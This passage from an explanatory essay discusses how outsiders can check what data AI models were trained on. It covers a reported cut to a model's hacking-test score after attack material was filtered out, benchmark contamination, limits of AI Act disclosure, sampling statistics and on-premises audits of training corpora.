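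High capability is just as ambiguous. The Next Web's October 2026 article *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training data. The score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, while the previous model had scored 33%. The fall suggests that the removal had an effect. The remaining 81% could come from general programming skill or from attack material that the filter missed, and the score alone can't show which. The 81% score matters for assessing the danger regardless of its source.

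### Training records and disclosure duties

Complete records of the training data show more directly than any of these tests whether a model was trained on particular data. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude from their 335 trials that transparent records of where the data came from remain the most reliable basis for claims about benchmark integrity, with statistical tests as supplementary evidence. The Soofi case supports this conclusion, because outsiders found the rephrased GPQA questions by reading the data soon after release, after the developers had missed them throughout training.

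Few developers have offered that kind of access. In October 2024, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues found that only 9 of 30 models came with public training data or published figures on their overlap with test sets (*Language model developers should report train-test overlap*). The AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but Dreyfus notes that the summary need not list every work. A newspaper may learn that a developer used news sites without learning whether it used a particular article.

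Even an open release can include training data that outsiders cannot search. The Soofi consortium licensed 193 million newspaper articles from a commercial archive, about 1.3% of its training mix. It documents commercially licensed sources only with aggregate statistics, so a journalist could not look up an individual article. Hazardous material should not be public at all. In both cases, an independent auditor could search the data on the developer's premises and publish only the result.

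The search must be targeted, because a random sample can't rule out rare documents. If an auditor reads 3,000 randomly chosen documents and finds nothing hazardous, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than about 0.1% of the corpus is hazardous. A corpus of a billion documents could still contain up to about a million hazardous ones. It is more efficient to search for known texts and close matches in meaning, and to read the documents that only just passed the filter.

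Statistical tests can in turn check the developer's records. If a developer hands over what it says is the training corpus, the auditor can test whether the model's likelihoods follow the recorded training order, the method that exposed the error in Pythia's documentation. This test would detect that the developer had supplied the wrong corpus, but not that a thousand documents were missing from the right one, so the auditor also needs the logs of what the developer downloaded, filtered and fed into each stage of training.
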